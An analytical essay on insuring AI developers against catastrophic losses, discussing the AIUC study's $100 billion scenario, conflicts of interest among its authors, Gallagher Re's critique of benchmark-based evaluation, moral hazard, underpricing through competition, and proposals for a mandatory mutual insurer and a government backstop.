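The study's best-known figure is about $100 billion in direct losses from a severe AI event. This is a scenario, not a forecast, so it describes how large the losses could be but not how often such an event might happen. A developer can use it as the loss from a severe event in a stress test, but needs another source for the frequency.

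PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that the wider losses could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew cover, businesses used less AI and investors moved away. These reactions could reinforce one another. The study compares the danger to the September 2001 attacks, which cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict terrorism cover.

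The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which published the study, certifies and insures AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist has predicted a $500 billion market for such insurance, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC therefore benefits if companies believe their existing cover is inadequate. The co-authors also included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers may want affordable cover and a government that pays for the worst losses. These interests wouldn't all bias the estimate in the same direction, but none of the groups has much to gain from concluding that specialised insurance is unnecessary. Rosanes notes that the study acknowledges the criticism of AIUC's interest and responds that existing policy wording is already causing uncertainty. This response supports the claim that policies are unclear better than it supports the $100 billion estimate.

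Insurers that do want to test the risk may lack suitable evidence. According to Global Reinsurance, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that current methods of evaluating AI models do not suit underwriting. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, whereas an insurer needs to know how it fails, how often, and whether failures would hit many clients at once. Developers also shape their models to do well on the benchmarks, which can inflate the scores. Gallagher Re wants models tested under realistic and hostile conditions, including for potential correlated failures, and retested as they change.

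Here Gallagher Re directly calls for outsiders to test dependence. The company earns money when insurers cover more risks, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of benchmarks. Its other proposals, such as measuring how often a model invents facts or makes inconsistent decisions, would help insurers price common mistakes but do little to measure the risk of a catastrophe that needs a determined attacker.

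Gallagher Re also worries about models that a developer releases only to selected partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Mythos, but the broker thinks insurers need independent evaluators to have access too. Otherwise insurers may charge extra for uncertainty, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Restricting a dangerous model may well reduce the risk, so the developer has to give evaluators access without releasing the model to everyone.

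Policy limits weaken an insurer's incentive to investigate how bad the largest disasters could be. Suppose two AI models each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, but one model's would cost $5 billion and the other's $500 billion. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion expects to pay $50 million a year for either. It has a financial reason to check the 1% estimate, but none to find out which model could do a hundred times more damage. According to the AIUC study, limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, which would still leave most of a $100 billion loss uninsured.

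Raising the limit creates a different problem, because greater cover increases moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this. Trout cites cases where insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others where they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

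Competition can also favour the lowest estimate. Suppose five unbiased insurers independently estimate the same expected loss, each with about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the correct figure. The lowest estimate will typically be less than half the correct figure, and the insurer that made it can offer the cheapest policy. Insurers also have a reason to choose catastrophe models with lower estimates, because they can then charge less or hold less capital. If a developer cites a cheap policy as proof of safety, the price may only reflect the estimate of the most optimistic insurer.

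To avoid some of these problems, Trout wants the law to require major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. (He works for AIUC, though he says it did not fund the research.) A mutual could compare several developers' risk models and look for suppliers and assumptions they share. Each member would also have a reason to want the others inspected, since it would help pay for their disasters. But higher risk estimates would raise every member's premium, so the members might prefer a lenient model. Trout's proposal bars insurers that a single developer owns and uses only for itself, but a mutual would still need reviewers whom its members could not dismiss.

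If a government backstop covered losses above $10 billion, insurers would have no financial reason to distinguish a $20 billion catastrophe from a $2 trillion one. Trout adds that developers may take less care if they expect a bailout. The state would then need its own testers for the largest losses. It could also collect data on AI risk from insurers, as the Treasury does in its terrorism data calls, and compare it with the developers' own figures.
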